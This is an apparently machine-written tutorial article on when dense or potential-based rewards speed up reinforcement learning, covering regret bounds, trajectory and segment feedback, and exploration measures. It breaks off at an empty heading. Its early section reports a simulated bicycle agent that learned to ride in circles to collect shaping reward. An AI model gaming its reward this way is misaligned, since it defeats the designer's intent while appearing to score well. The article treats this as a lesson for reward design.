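# When dense rewards speed up reinforcement learning: theory and limits

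## Rewards, potentials and how learning speed is measured

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, called the agent or the learner, learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a maze, a video game or a simulated robot, and after each action receives a number, the reward. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Whoever writes the reward function can usually choose how much guidance to put into it. A sparse reward is zero except at rare events, such as a win at the end of a game. A dense reward varies informatively at most steps, for instance by rising whenever a robot's hand gets closer to the object it should grasp.

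Practitioners often prefer dense rewards because a learner with a sparse reward can go a very long time without feedback. Theorists have tried to work out how much experience a denser reward saves, for which learners, and when it fails to help or does harm. Their results rely on a few definitions.

### The model of a task

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, T is the number of steps in an episode (one attempt at the task), and K is the number of episodes. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. V*(s) is the highest expected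 return achievable from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the highest achievable after taking action a in s.

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with five cells in a column. The episode ends at either end cell, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the bottom one. The goal is two moves down from the middle cell. With γ = 0.9, Q* for moving down from there is 0.9. Moving up first takes two extra moves, so its Q* is 0.9³ = 0.729. Both actions have a Q* of 1 when γ = 1, because the agent can still reach the goal after a detour, and a Q* of 0 when γ = 0.

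The action gap is the difference in value between the best action in a state and the next best. In the middle cell, the gap is 0.171 at γ = 0.9 and zero at both γ = 0 and γ = 1. A learner estimates values from noisy samples, and the number of samples it needs to tell two actions apart grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap.

### A combination lock

As an example, suppose a learner sets the 20 positions of a lock to 0 or 1 in turn, so T = 20 and A = 2. Only one code is correct. The learner receives a reward of 1 after the last choice if all 20 choices were right, and 0 otherwise. The state records how many choices the learner has made and whether all of them were right, so there are 39 states in which the learner makes a choice (one at the start and two at each of the 19 later positions). The learner can recognise a state it has visited before, but the state's label doesn't show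 whether the choices so far were all right.

Without discounting, if every earlier choice was right, the right choice has value 1 and a wrong one has value 0, so the action gap is 1. With γ = 0.9, the gap at the first position is 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.135.

Random play enters the correct code with probability 2⁻²⁰ per episode, so it needs an average of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 episodes, or about 21 million steps, to get the reward once. Every episode before that returns zero.

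In the dense version of the lock, the learner receives a reward of 1 for each right choice, whatever it chose before. The correct code earns 20 and random play earns 10 on average. If the learner knows that each reward depends only on the position and the choice, it can work out the code in one episode, because a reward of 1 means the choice was right and a reward of 0 means the other one was.

### Two ways to count the cost

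Sample complexity is the number of steps or episodes a learner needs to find a good enough policy. Definitions differ in what counts as good enough. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, use a strict one: the smallest number of steps after which the algorithm has at least an even chance of returning an optimal policy. On the sparse lock, random play reaches an even chance of having found the code after about 727,000 episodes. (That is fewer than the average of 1.05 million, because a few very unlucky runs pull the average up.)

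Regret is the total reward lost during learning, compared with acting optimally from the start. A learner that plays the sparse lock at random until it succeeds, then repeats the winning code, loses 1 per failed episode and has an expected regret of 1,048,575. The learner with the dense reward fails only one episode, so its regret is 1. This comparison is fair only if both learners are measured with the same reward, here the original reward for opening the lock. The convention in the literature is also to train with the dense reward and evaluate with the original one.

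Regret counts every failure during learning, while sample complexity does not measure how badly the learner performs in that time. Experimental papers often report neither and compare areas under learning curves instead.

### Many rewards, one optimal policy

Entering the correct code is optimal under both versions of the lock, although nineteen right choices earn nothing in the sparse version and 19 out of 20 in the dense one. Doubling every reward would not change the optimal policy either. Different rewards can therefore have the same optimal policy, so a designer can choose one that is easier to learn from.

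Density also depends less than one might expect on how often the reward is nonzero. In a maze that gives a reward of −1 for every step until the exit, every step has a nonzero reward, but good and bad moves get the same one. A learner that has never found the exit therefore gets no more direction from these rewards than from rewards of zero.

Added rewards can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In an experiment that Randløv and Alstrøm published in 1998, an agent controlling a simulated bicycle earned reward for driving towards its goal and received no penalty for driving away. It learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

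Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of addition that is safe in every MDP. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, the potential, which typically expresses a guess at how promising the state is. On each move from s to s′ the learner receives, on top of the original reward,

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is potential-based shaping. Under such a rule, a bicycle gains reward when it approaches the goal and loses that reward when it turns away. Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any other added reward may lead to suboptimal policies without further assumptions about the task. Rescaling all rewards by a positive factor is an exception. The dense lock needs such assumptions because its extra rewards are not differences of a potential over its 39 states. They are safe only because the episode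 has a fixed length and the learner cannot collect the same reward twice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised the full set of reward transformations that preserve a task's optimal policies.

### Why the potentials cancel

Over an episode of three steps the shaping rewards, each with its discount, add up to

$$(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)) + \gamma(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)) + \gamma^2(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)) = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0).$$

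Summing the discounted shaping rewards over T steps cancels the intermediate potentials and leaves $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The learner's choices do not affect $\Phi(s_0)$, but they can affect the potential of the last state. If the final term depends on where the policy finishes, maximizing the shaped return is no longer the same as maximizing the original one, as *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes. The usual remedy, which Grześ worked out in 2017, is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode can end.

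The same fact shows up in the values. Q* satisfies the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, subtracts Φ(s) from both sides, and adds and subtracts γΦ(s′) on the right. What comes out is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with

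$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

The values of all actions in a state drop by the same amount, so the best action stays best and the action gap does not change. The identity also holds for the value of any fixed policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

For the lock, let Φ be the number of choices made so far if all were right, and zero after a mistake or at the end. With γ = 1, the learner now receives a shaping reward of 1 for each right choice up to the 19th, and a mistake or the final step subtracts the shaping reward received so far. An attempt with 19 right choices and a mistake at the end totals 0, as in the sparse lock. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) concludes more generally that if the only reward is at the goal and the final potential is zero, all finite episodes that miss the goal have the same return.

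### The guarantee and the speed of learning

None of this concerns learning speed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) splits the theory into two questions: whether a solution of the shaped task still solves the original, and whether the shaped task is easier to solve. The first question has established answers. Work on the second is more limited, and each result applies only to a particular construction.

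*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) shows that two potentials with the same policy-invariance guarantee can affect learning differently. The experiment used PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, to train agents on a 9×9 grid crossed by a line of lava with one opening. The agents saw only a 7×7 or 5×5 window around themselves. One potential was the length of the shortest safe path to the goal and the other was the straight-line distance, both with a minus sign so that closer states have higher potential. The shortest-path potential beat both the sparse reward and the straight-line potential, with differences in area under the curve of 0.27 to 0.39. The straight-line potential did no better than no shaping at all. With ten runs per condition and corrected p-values as high as 0.0499, the size of the shortest-path potential's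 advantage is uncertain.

The straight-line potential also more than doubled deaths in lava early in training, and the formula explains why. The potential is negative on the way to the goal and zero in any state that ends the episode, including lava. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava therefore earns a shaping reward of about +0.5, compared with about +0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Total shaping over the episode is the same for both routes, so entering the lava is never optimal. But PPO learns from rewards step by step and over short stretches, and early in training its policy is still close to random.

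### What a denser reward can change

A denser reward can change where the learner explores. A learner that favours choices rewarded so far spends its episodes close to the correct code. Once it has the first ten positions of the lock right, randomly guessing the other ten takes 1,024 episodes on average, compared with about a million for guessing all twenty.

A dense reward can also change how easily the learner can tell actions apart. Suppose the learner plays at random and compares the average return after a right first choice with the average after a wrong one. The difference is 2⁻¹⁹, or about two in a million, in the sparse lock and 1 in the dense lock. In the dense lock, the other 19 choices add noise with a standard deviation of about 2.2 per episode, so a few dozen episodes of each kind are enough to detect the difference.

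Finally, there is the matter of how far ahead the learner must look. The first choice in the sparse lock has no visible consequence until step 20, and in the dense lock it has one at once.

These effects need not come together, as the potential-based lock shows.

| Version of the lock (γ = 1) | Return of the correct code | Return with only the last choice wrong | Advantage of a right first choice under random play | Steps until the first choice affects a reward |
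|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1 | 0 | 2⁻¹⁹ | 20 |
| Dense | 20 | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| Potential-based | 1 | 0 | 2⁻¹⁹ | 1 |

A learner that compares actions by their total return to the end of the episode gains nothing from the potential, because the shaping cancels out of every comparison. Shaping can help a great deal if the learner gives extra weight to the next reward or updates its estimates one step at a time. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for simple table-based learners that use one-step updates, shaping has the same effect as changing the initial value estimates.

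How the learner explores matters as much as how it scores actions. Myopic exploration means random deviation from the current policy. The standard example is ε-greedy, which takes the action that currently looks best with probability 1 − ε and a random one otherwise. In the sparse lock, all estimates are zero until the first success, so a learner that breaks ties at random plays exactly like the random player until then. Systematic exploration treats whatever is still uncertain as if it were good, for example by adding a bonus for actions the learner has seldom tried in a given state. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a bound of S·A·T steps for one such algorithm, R-MAX, in tasks without randomness. For the lock that is 39 × 2 × 20 = 1,560 steps, or 78 episodes, because there are 78 state-action pairs and each episode can try a new one.

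This works only because the learner recognises states it has been in before. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm, some task without randomness takes at least $T(\lceil A^T/2\rceil - 1)$ steps, which is about 10.5 million for 20 steps and two actions. The hard case is a lock in which every partial code is its own state, so nothing learned on one sequence carries over to another. In that lock, even a systematic learner has about half a million codes to try, and a dense reward helps it nearly as much as it helps the random player.

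## What dense rewards save a learner that explores systematically

A learner that explores systematically needs at most 78 episodes to open the sparse lock, so a denser reward can save far fewer episodes than with random play. How much it can save in general depends on how such learners work.

### Optimism under uncertainty

R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Until a count reaches a fixed threshold, R-MAX assumes that the action leads to the highest possible reward forever. It follows the best policy under these assumptions. If that policy never reaches an under-tried action, the estimates of rewards and transitions are accurate everywhere it goes, so it is close to optimal. Otherwise, the count for that action goes up, which can happen only a limited number of times because S states and A actions give only S·A counts to fill.

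UCBVI (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) estimates from experience where each action leads. It then computes the value of every action backwards from the last step of the episode, adding a bonus that is proportional to 1/√n once the action has been tried n times. The learner takes the action with the highest total.

The regret bound comes from adding up these bonuses. With high probability the inflated values are at least as high as the true ones, so the reward lost in an episode is at most about the sum of the bonuses along its path. For one action in one state, the terms 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n add up to about 2√n. Over K episodes the learner takes TK steps, and the total is largest if it spreads them evenly over all S·A state-action pairs, which gives 2√(SA·TK). If each step pays between 0 and 1, a careful analysis allows bonuses that scale with √T. The regret is then of order

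$$T\sqrt{SAK},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors and terms that matter less as K grows. Murphy gives this as the best possible worst-case rate for tasks with a finite table of states.

The reward affects the calculation only through its maximum size per step. Giving rewards at every step instead of once per episode makes no difference, because the learner spends most of its time finding out where its actions lead.

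A worst-case bound covers the hardest task with a given S, A and T, so a dense reward may still help on an easier one. In the dense lock, a learner that knows no step can give a reward above 1 has no reason to try the alternative once a choice has earned 1. If it breaks ties in favour of choices that have already earned a reward, it fails once for each position where its first guess was wrong, or ten times on average. The limit of 78 episodes applies to both versions of the lock. The dense reward therefore saves this learner some episodes, but only a tiny fraction of the number it saves random play.

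Researchers have also derived *gap-dependent* bounds, which shrink when the best action in each state is clearly better than the rest. *Gap-Dependent Bounds for Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes that algorithms in practice often beat their worst-case guarantees on these easier tasks. But potential-based shaping doesn't change the action gaps, so a bound that depends on the reward only through its gaps and range can't show any benefit from shaping that keeps rewards within that range.

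### Exploring with no reward at all

In 2020, Jin, Krishnamurthy, Simchowitz and Yu studied reward-free exploration, in which the learner first explores without receiving any reward. It then receives one or more reward functions and has to compute a near-optimal policy for each, with no further experience. The number of episodes their algorithm needs grows with S²A (and with T and the accuracy demanded), and they proved that no algorithm can do much better in its dependence on S and A.

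If the learner observes a single reward from the start, the S²A factor falls to SA. So in the worst case, ignoring powers of T, observing the reward during exploration saves a factor of about S. The extra factor arises because a learner exploring without the reward must prepare for one placed at any state, so it needs to know more precisely where each action leads.

A learner without rewards can map the lock within the same 78 episodes. Once told which final choice opens the lock, and in which state, it can work out the whole code from its map.

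### A complexity measure that includes the reward

These bounds don't account for the reward's shape. Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, revised one of the bounds to include it, then examined how much a potential can change the revised bound. They studied tasks without episodes, in which the learner acts for N steps in a row and tries to maximize its average reward per step.

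The standard algorithm for this setting is UCRL2, by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010). It keeps a range of plausible rewards and transition probabilities for each state-action pair and follows the best policy for the most favourable task within those ranges. Its regret is at most of order DS√(AN), where D is the diameter, the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes between the two states that are farthest apart. The diameter doesn't depend on rewards, so, as Dai and Walter point out, the bound would be the same in a task that gave the maximum reward for every action, where no learner could have any regret.

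They replaced the diameter with the maximum expected hitting cost, κ. Let r_max be the highest reward a step can pay, and let each step cost the difference between r_max and the reward it does pay. The hitting cost c(s, s′) is the expected total cost of getting from s to s′ by the cheapest policy:

$$c(s,s') = \min_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} (r_{\max} - r_t)\right], \qquad \kappa = \max_{s,s'} c(s,s'),$$

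where h is the number of steps until the learner reaches s′. A step never costs more than r_max, so κ is at most r_max·D. With a sparse reward nearly every step costs the full r_max, and κ is close to that limit.

The reason κ can stand in for the diameter is that it limits how much an optimistic learner can overrate one state relative to another. From s, the learner could always travel to s′ and continue as if it had started there. What it misses by the detour is at most r_max per step, minus the rewards it picks up on the way, which is exactly the hitting cost. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 after N steps is then at most

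$$34\,\max\{1,\kappa\}\,S\sqrt{AN\log(N/\delta)}.$$

### Why a potential changes κ by at most a factor of two

Shaping in this setting adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, without a discount. On a trip from s to s′ the intermediate potentials cancel, so the shaped cost is

$$c_\Phi(s,s') = c(s,s') + \Phi(s) - \Phi(s').$$

A potential can raise the reward for one leg of a round trip only by lowering the reward for the other leg by the same amount, so the total reward stays the same.

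Now let s and s′ be the pair with the highest cost, so that c(s, s′) = κ. After shaping, the new maximum κ_Φ is at least as large as the dearer of the two legs, and the dearer leg is at least half the round trip:

$$\kappa_\Phi \;\ge\; \tfrac12\left[c(s,s') + c(s',s)\right] \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,\kappa.$$

The last step holds because no cost is negative. Subtracting Φ turns the shaped task back into the original, so the same argument gives κ ≥ ½κ_Φ. A potential can therefore at best halve κ and at worst double it.

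Dai and Walter illustrate this with a two-state task where r_max = 1. Every action gives a reward of 0.89 in the first state and 0.90 in the second, so the learner should get to the second state and stay there. Each state has one action that keeps the learner there and one that moves it to the other state with probability 0.05. Moving takes 20 steps on average, so the diameter is 20. Compared with earning r_max at every step, the learner loses an average of 20 × 0.11 = 2.2 in reward when moving from the first state to the second, and 20 × 0.10 = 2.0 when moving back. κ is the larger of these, 2.2.

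Both actions in a state give the same immediate reward, so these rewards don't help the learner choose. With a potential of 0 in the first state and 0.1 in the second, trying to move from the first state gives an average reward of 0.895 and staying gives 0.89. In the second state, trying to move gives 0.895 and staying gives 0.90. The better action now has the higher immediate reward in both states, so a learner that looks only one step ahead would choose correctly. But κ falls only from 2.2 to 2.1, because the potential adds 0.1 to the cost of moving between the states in one direction and subtracts 0.1 in the other.

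The reduction in κ could approach one half only if the expected hitting cost of the way back were close to zero. With a reward of 1 in the second state, a suitable potential would lower κ from 2.2 to 1.1.

The theorem requires κ to be finite and the best achievable average reward to be below r_max. Otherwise the minimum-cost policy for a trip might never reach its destination, and the potentials would not cancel. The shaped rewards must also stay between 0 and r_max. A designer who doesn't know the task can't be sure that a given potential meets this condition, and Dai and Walter say this makes it hard to apply their result directly to shaping in practice. Raising r_max to allow a larger potential doesn't get around the limit, because it also raises the cost of every step.

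The theorem limits how much shaping can change an upper bound on regret, but the regret itself might change by more or less. Dai and Walter expect that shaping could matter more for other learners, such as those that use ε-greedy exploration. Their argument also covers only potential-based shaping. Other dense rewards can change the cost of a round trip, but the theorem then doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

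### When the learner hears only a total

So far the learner has seen a reward at every step, even if most were zero. In many applications, nobody scores the steps individually, though they differ in quality. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, give the example of a self-driving car, where a person can rate a whole drive much more easily than each action. In their setting, the learner sees the states it visited and the actions it took, but receives only the sum of the rewards at the end.

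The sum of the rewards still contains a lot of information. Suppose the dense lock reports only the total number of right choices, and the learner knows that each reward depends only on the position and the choice. It can enter any code, then flip one choice per episode and see whether the total goes up or down. This reveals the code after 20 episodes, compared with one episode when the learner sees the reward at each step.

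Efroni and colleagues extend this to noisy rewards and arbitrary tasks. Each episode gives one equation, in which the reported total equals the sum of each state-action pair's unknown reward times its number of visits, plus noise. Least squares then estimates all S·A rewards. When the learner knows the transition probabilities in advance, their optimistic algorithm has regret of order SAT√K, but it must solve an intractable optimization problem. A tractable version that also learns the transitions has regret of order S²A^{3/2}T^{3/2}√K.

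Both grow faster with S and A than the T√(SAK) for step-by-step rewards, but they are upper bounds for particular algorithms, so other algorithms might do better. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, lowered the bound to √(SAT³K) for large K and showed that this is nearly optimal. This rate has the same form as the best rate for step-by-step rewards in tasks whose transition probabilities vary over the episode. It exceeds T√(SAK) by a factor of √T, so in the worst case, giving the learner only the total reward multiplies regret by at most √T, whatever the values of S and A.

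### Finer totals and finer verdicts

An intermediate arrangement divides the episode into m equal segments and gives the learner feedback once per segment. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, studied two kinds of feedback. One is the sum of the segment's rewards plus noise. The other is a thumbs up or down, where the probability of a thumbs up is 1/(1 + e^{−x}) and x is the segment's total reward.

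With sums, cutting the episode finer hardly helps. When the learner knows the transitions, the regret is at most of order SA√(TK) and, on the hardest tasks, at least of order √(SATK). Neither contains m, apart from logarithmic factors. Regret depends on how well the learner can predict the total reward of an episode. One report on 100 steps contains the noise of 100 steps, and so do 20 reports on five steps each once the learner adds them up. The gap of √(SA) between the two bounds leaves some room for an effect of m, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, closed the corresponding gap for a broader class of tasks, and m did not appear there either. (The lock that reported its total had no noise. Its learner paid a one-time price of about 20 episodes, which doesn't grow with K.)

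With thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, by contrast, the upper bound on regret contains the factor exp(T·r_max/2m), and Du and colleagues proved that an exponential factor of almost this size is unavoidable. The table uses their experimental settings, T = 100 and r_max = 0.5, to compare two episodes that earn their reward evenly, one worth 50 in total and the other 40.

| Segments (m) | Factor exp(T·r_max/2m) | Chance of thumbs up per segment, episode worth 50 | Same, episode worth 40 |
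|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | differs from 1 by about 10⁻²² | differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 4 | 518 | 0.999996 | 0.99995 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

If the learner received a single verdict on the whole episode, it would be a thumbs up for both every time, and the learner could never tell them apart. With a verdict on each of 20 segments, it can tell them apart after enough episodes. Going from one segment to 20 removes nearly all of the exponential factor, and the other 80 verdicts add little.

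The experiments agree with both results. With thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, on a task with nine states and five actions, regret over 30,000 episodes rose sharply as the number of segments fell from 20 to 1. Regret barely changed with sum feedback on a three-state task. Both tasks are tiny, so the experiments show little about larger problems.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether cutting the episode at well-chosen points works better than cutting it at regular intervals. In their analysis, the difficulty each segment adds grows exponentially with its length, so one long segment can cancel the benefit of the shorter ones, and equal lengths are best. Equal lengths also did best in their experiments, which cut 24-step episodes into four or six segments. It is still unknown whether a cleverer algorithm could benefit from uneven cuts.

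Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, had already shown that an agent can learn from one good-or-bad label per episode. Their agent maximizes the chance of a good label, whereas Du's maximizes the underlying reward. An episode worth 50 is hardly more likely to be labeled good than one worth 40, but its reward is much higher, so the two regrets are not comparable.

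### Seeing states matters more than seeing rewards

All these learners see the states they pass through. In *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026) studied a learner that sees only the total reward of each episode. They proved that its regret must grow as A^{T/2}√K on some tasks, even with only two states at each step. For 20 steps and two actions, A^{T/2} is 1,024, and it doubles with every two steps added. Removing only the step-by-step rewards slows a systematic learner by a modest factor, but removing the states as well can bring back exponential growth in the length of the episode.

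The main concern is therefore S, the number of states. Regret can never exceed TK when each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and T√(SAK) is smaller than TK only if K is larger than S·A, so the guarantee is trivial until the learner has played more episodes than there are state-action pairs. In the lock where every partial code is its own state, there are about a million states and two million pairs, so random play would probably have found the code before the guarantee became useful. A robot that sees a black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels could face 2¹⁰⁰ states.

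Worst-case optimality does not reliably predict performance, even on small tasks. *Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) questions whether algorithms with optimal bounds solve table-based problems well in practice, and reports an algorithm that beat existing ones in both regret and computing time.

Liu and colleagues avoid the dependence on the number of states, S, by assuming that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of each state-action pair. Their regret bounds depend on d instead, and the findings about summed rewards and thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback carry over. But somebody has to supply features for which the assumption holds.

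A dense reward can also let the learner avoid visiting most of the states, which can save far more than a factor of two. If the potential is close to V*, an optimistic learner can rule out whole regions without exploring them. Dai and Walter's theorem doesn't contradict this, because it holds S fixed and compares only κ.

Many learners trained with dense rewards aren't optimistic. The PPO agents in the lava experiment explored through the randomness of their policies, kept no count of what they had tried, and had no guarantee of the form T√(SAK).

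## Why sparse rewards defeat random exploration

Random play takes about a million episodes to open the sparse lock because it has to make 20 right choices in a row. Even very simple tasks can cause the same problem. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (Liu and Brunskill, 2018) discusses a standard example called the chain, a row of n + 1 states with the goal at the right end. In each state, one action moves the learner one state to the right and the other sends it back to the start.

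Suppose a chain has its only reward n steps to the right of the start, and any move left sends the learner back to the start. A learner that always moves right reaches the reward in n steps. A learner that picks left or right with equal probability must happen to move right n times in a row, which takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 steps on average. For n = 20 that is about 2.1 million steps instead of 20, and each extra state roughly doubles the average.

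The wait is exponential in the original chain because half of all moves send the learner back to the start, not because the goal is far away. If the second action instead moved the learner one state to the left (and left it in place at the start), random play would reach the goal after n(n + 1) steps on average, or 420 for n = 20.

### Covering length

Liu and Brunskill looked for a property of a task that guarantees random play explores it well. They studied Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of Q* for every action in every state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. Their learner acts at random for a fixed number of steps, then always takes the action with the highest estimate.

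The covering length L is the number of steps after which random play has at least an even chance of having tried every action in every state, wherever it began. Even-Dar and Mansour had shown in 2003 that the time Q-learning needs is polynomial in L, so the remaining question was when L is small. Liu and Brunskill proved that

$$L \le 8A\ln(4SA)\left(\frac{2\ln(2/\varphi_{\min})}{\ln\frac{2}{2-\lambda}}+1\right)\sum_s\frac{1}{\varphi(s)}.$$

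Here φ(s) is the long-run share of time that random play spends in state s, and φ_min is the smallest of these shares. The number λ lies between 0 and 2 and is close to zero if the task has a bottleneck, such as a narrow door between two large rooms. The large bracket is the number of steps after which random play, from any starting point, has had at least a φ(s)/2 chance of visiting s. The learner needs about A·ln(4SA) visits to a state to try every action there, and the sum adds the waiting times for all states.

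In the chain, φ halves with every state to the right, so 1/φ_min grows like 2^S and the bound is exponential. In most grid worlds, each move can be reversed by the opposite move. The fraction of time φ that a random explorer spends in each cell is then proportional to the number of moves connecting that cell to its neighbours, so 1/φ_min is at most of order S·A. The explorer can therefore find a single reward in a far corner in a polynomial number of steps.

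Liu and Brunskill use the same idea to explain why ε-greedy learners did well on the Atari game *Pong* and badly on *Montezuma's Revenge*. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a mistake kills the player and returns it to the start, as in the chain. *Pong* also restarts, but from more varied positions. The explanation is plausible but informal, because their model of *Pong* ignores the ball's speed and the edges of the field, and they did not compute L for either game.

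The covering length depends only on the transitions, so it is the same for every reward. It is about 1.4 million episodes for both the sparse and the dense lock, because random play almost never gets the first 19 choices all right. A short covering length is enough for random exploration to succeed, but a good reward can make up for a long one, as in the dense lock, which a learner can solve in one episode.

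### A reward at the goal or a penalty for every step

In 1991, Whitehead showed that Q-learning can take exponentially many steps to reach a goal for the first time if all its estimates start at zero. Koenig and Simmons found in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (1993) that this depends on how the designer defines the reward. They extended the analysis in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996). In tasks without randomness, Q-learning becomes tractable if every action gives a negative reward, or if the estimates start at values other than zero.

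The chain shows how a penalty helps. Let γ = 1, let each new estimate replace the old one, and let the learner always take the action with the highest estimate, breaking ties at random. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, all estimates stay at zero until the first success, as in the sparse lock, so the learner acts at random for 2.1 million steps on average.

With a reward of −1 for every step and nothing at the goal, the learner's estimate for an action falls to −1 after the first try. The untried action in the same state is still at 0, so the learner takes it on the next visit. Once it has tried both, the best estimate in that state is below zero, which lowers the estimates of actions that lead there. The states near the start gradually look worse than those further along, and the learner moves on.

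We can bound how long this can take. Let U(s) be the best estimate in state s. A step from s to s′ changes the estimate of the chosen action from U(s) to U(s′) − 1, so the sum of all estimates falls by 1 + U(s) − U(s′). Over a walk the U terms cancel, much as potentials do, and the sum falls by about 1 per step. No estimate can fall below minus the true number of steps to the goal, which is at most S, the number of states. With A actions per state there are S·A estimates, so the learner must reach the goal within roughly S²A steps. For the chain with n = 20, an exact count gives at most 650 steps.

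This requires deterministic transitions, a goal reachable from every state, and a separate estimate for every state and action. A neural network doesn't keep separate estimates, so when it lowers the value of an action it has tried, it may also lower the values of actions it hasn't.

The penalty is the same everywhere, so it doesn't indicate where the goal is, as in the maze example at the start. It helps because a starting estimate of zero is too high when every step gives a reward of −1, and this optimism in effect makes the learner explore systematically. Other starting estimates can remove the effect. With γ = 0.9, a learner that never reaches the goal has a return of −10. If all estimates start at −10, an update gives −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10, so nothing changes and the learner is back to acting randomly. A learner rewarded only at the goal explores well if its estimates start at 1, because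 an update lowers the estimate for an unrewarded action to 0.9.

### Why policy gradients stall

PPO and related policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. They compute how a small change in each policy parameter would affect the expected return, then move the parameters in the direction that increases it.

Suppose a policy for the lock has one parameter θ for each position and makes the right choice there with probability p = 1/(1 + e^{−θ}). The expected return in the sparse lock is the product of the 20 probabilities. Its derivative with respect to one parameter is the product times (1 − p). If all the probabilities are one half, this derivative is 2⁻²¹, or about 0.0000005. The expected return in the dense lock is the sum of the probabilities, so its derivative is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half.

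With a step size of 1, the learner in the dense lock needs 13 updates to raise every probability to 90%. The learner in the sparse lock needs more than 200,000, even if it computes the gradient exactly. In practice it has to estimate the gradient from episodes. A batch of 1,000 episodes has about one chance in a thousand of containing a success, and without a success all the returns are zero, so the estimate is zero too.

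Agarwal, Kakade, Lee and Mahajan proved in 2021 that, on a chain with a distant reward, the policy gradient can be exponentially small in the length of the chain while the policy is far from optimal. A small gradient usually suggests that a policy is close to a local optimum, so training can appear to have converged.

### The myopic exploration gap

Covering length ignores the reward, and the lock is only one example. In *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) looked for a measure that includes both the transitions and the reward. Their learner stores all its experience. Before each episode, it fits its estimates of Q* to all of it by least squares, then follows the policy that looks best, with some random deviation.

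A learner like this mostly tries behavior close to its current policy. If the policy prefers the wrong choice at all 20 positions of the lock, an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 makes a given right choice with probability ε/A = 0.05. It enters the whole code with probability 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶, which is far worse than random play. But the learner only needs to find some better policy nearby and can then continue from there, so it doesn't have to find the optimal policy in one go.

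Dann and colleagues turned this into a number, the myopic exploration gap α. Take the current policy π and any better policy π′. The gain is the difference between their expected returns, V^{π′} − V^π. Next, compare how often each policy and the exploring learner visit each action in each state, at each step of the episode. Let c be the smallest number, at least 1, such that neither π nor π′ makes any of these visits more than c times as often as the exploring learner. Then

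$$\alpha(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \frac{V^{\pi'} - V^{\pi}}{\sqrt{c}}.$$

The square root appears because detecting a gain of g, like detecting an action gap, takes on the order of 1/g² relevant samples. If only about one episode in c is relevant, the learner needs on the order of c/g² = 1/α² episodes.

The theorem confirms this estimate. If α is at least some fixed value for every policy in a set of suboptimal ones, the learner prefers a policy from that set in at most order T²d/α² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The number d measures how complex the learner's value functions are, and for a table it is at most of order S·A. There are also tasks in which the learner needs at least of order S/α² episodes, so the dependence on α can't be improved in general. The theorem assumes that the learner's class of functions contains Q* and that the learner finds the best fit exactly, which neural networks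 don't guarantee.

For ε-greedy exploration, α is at least (ε/A)^{T/2} times how far the policy's return falls below the best policy's. This gives a worst-case bound that grows as (A/ε)^T.

### Breadcrumbs

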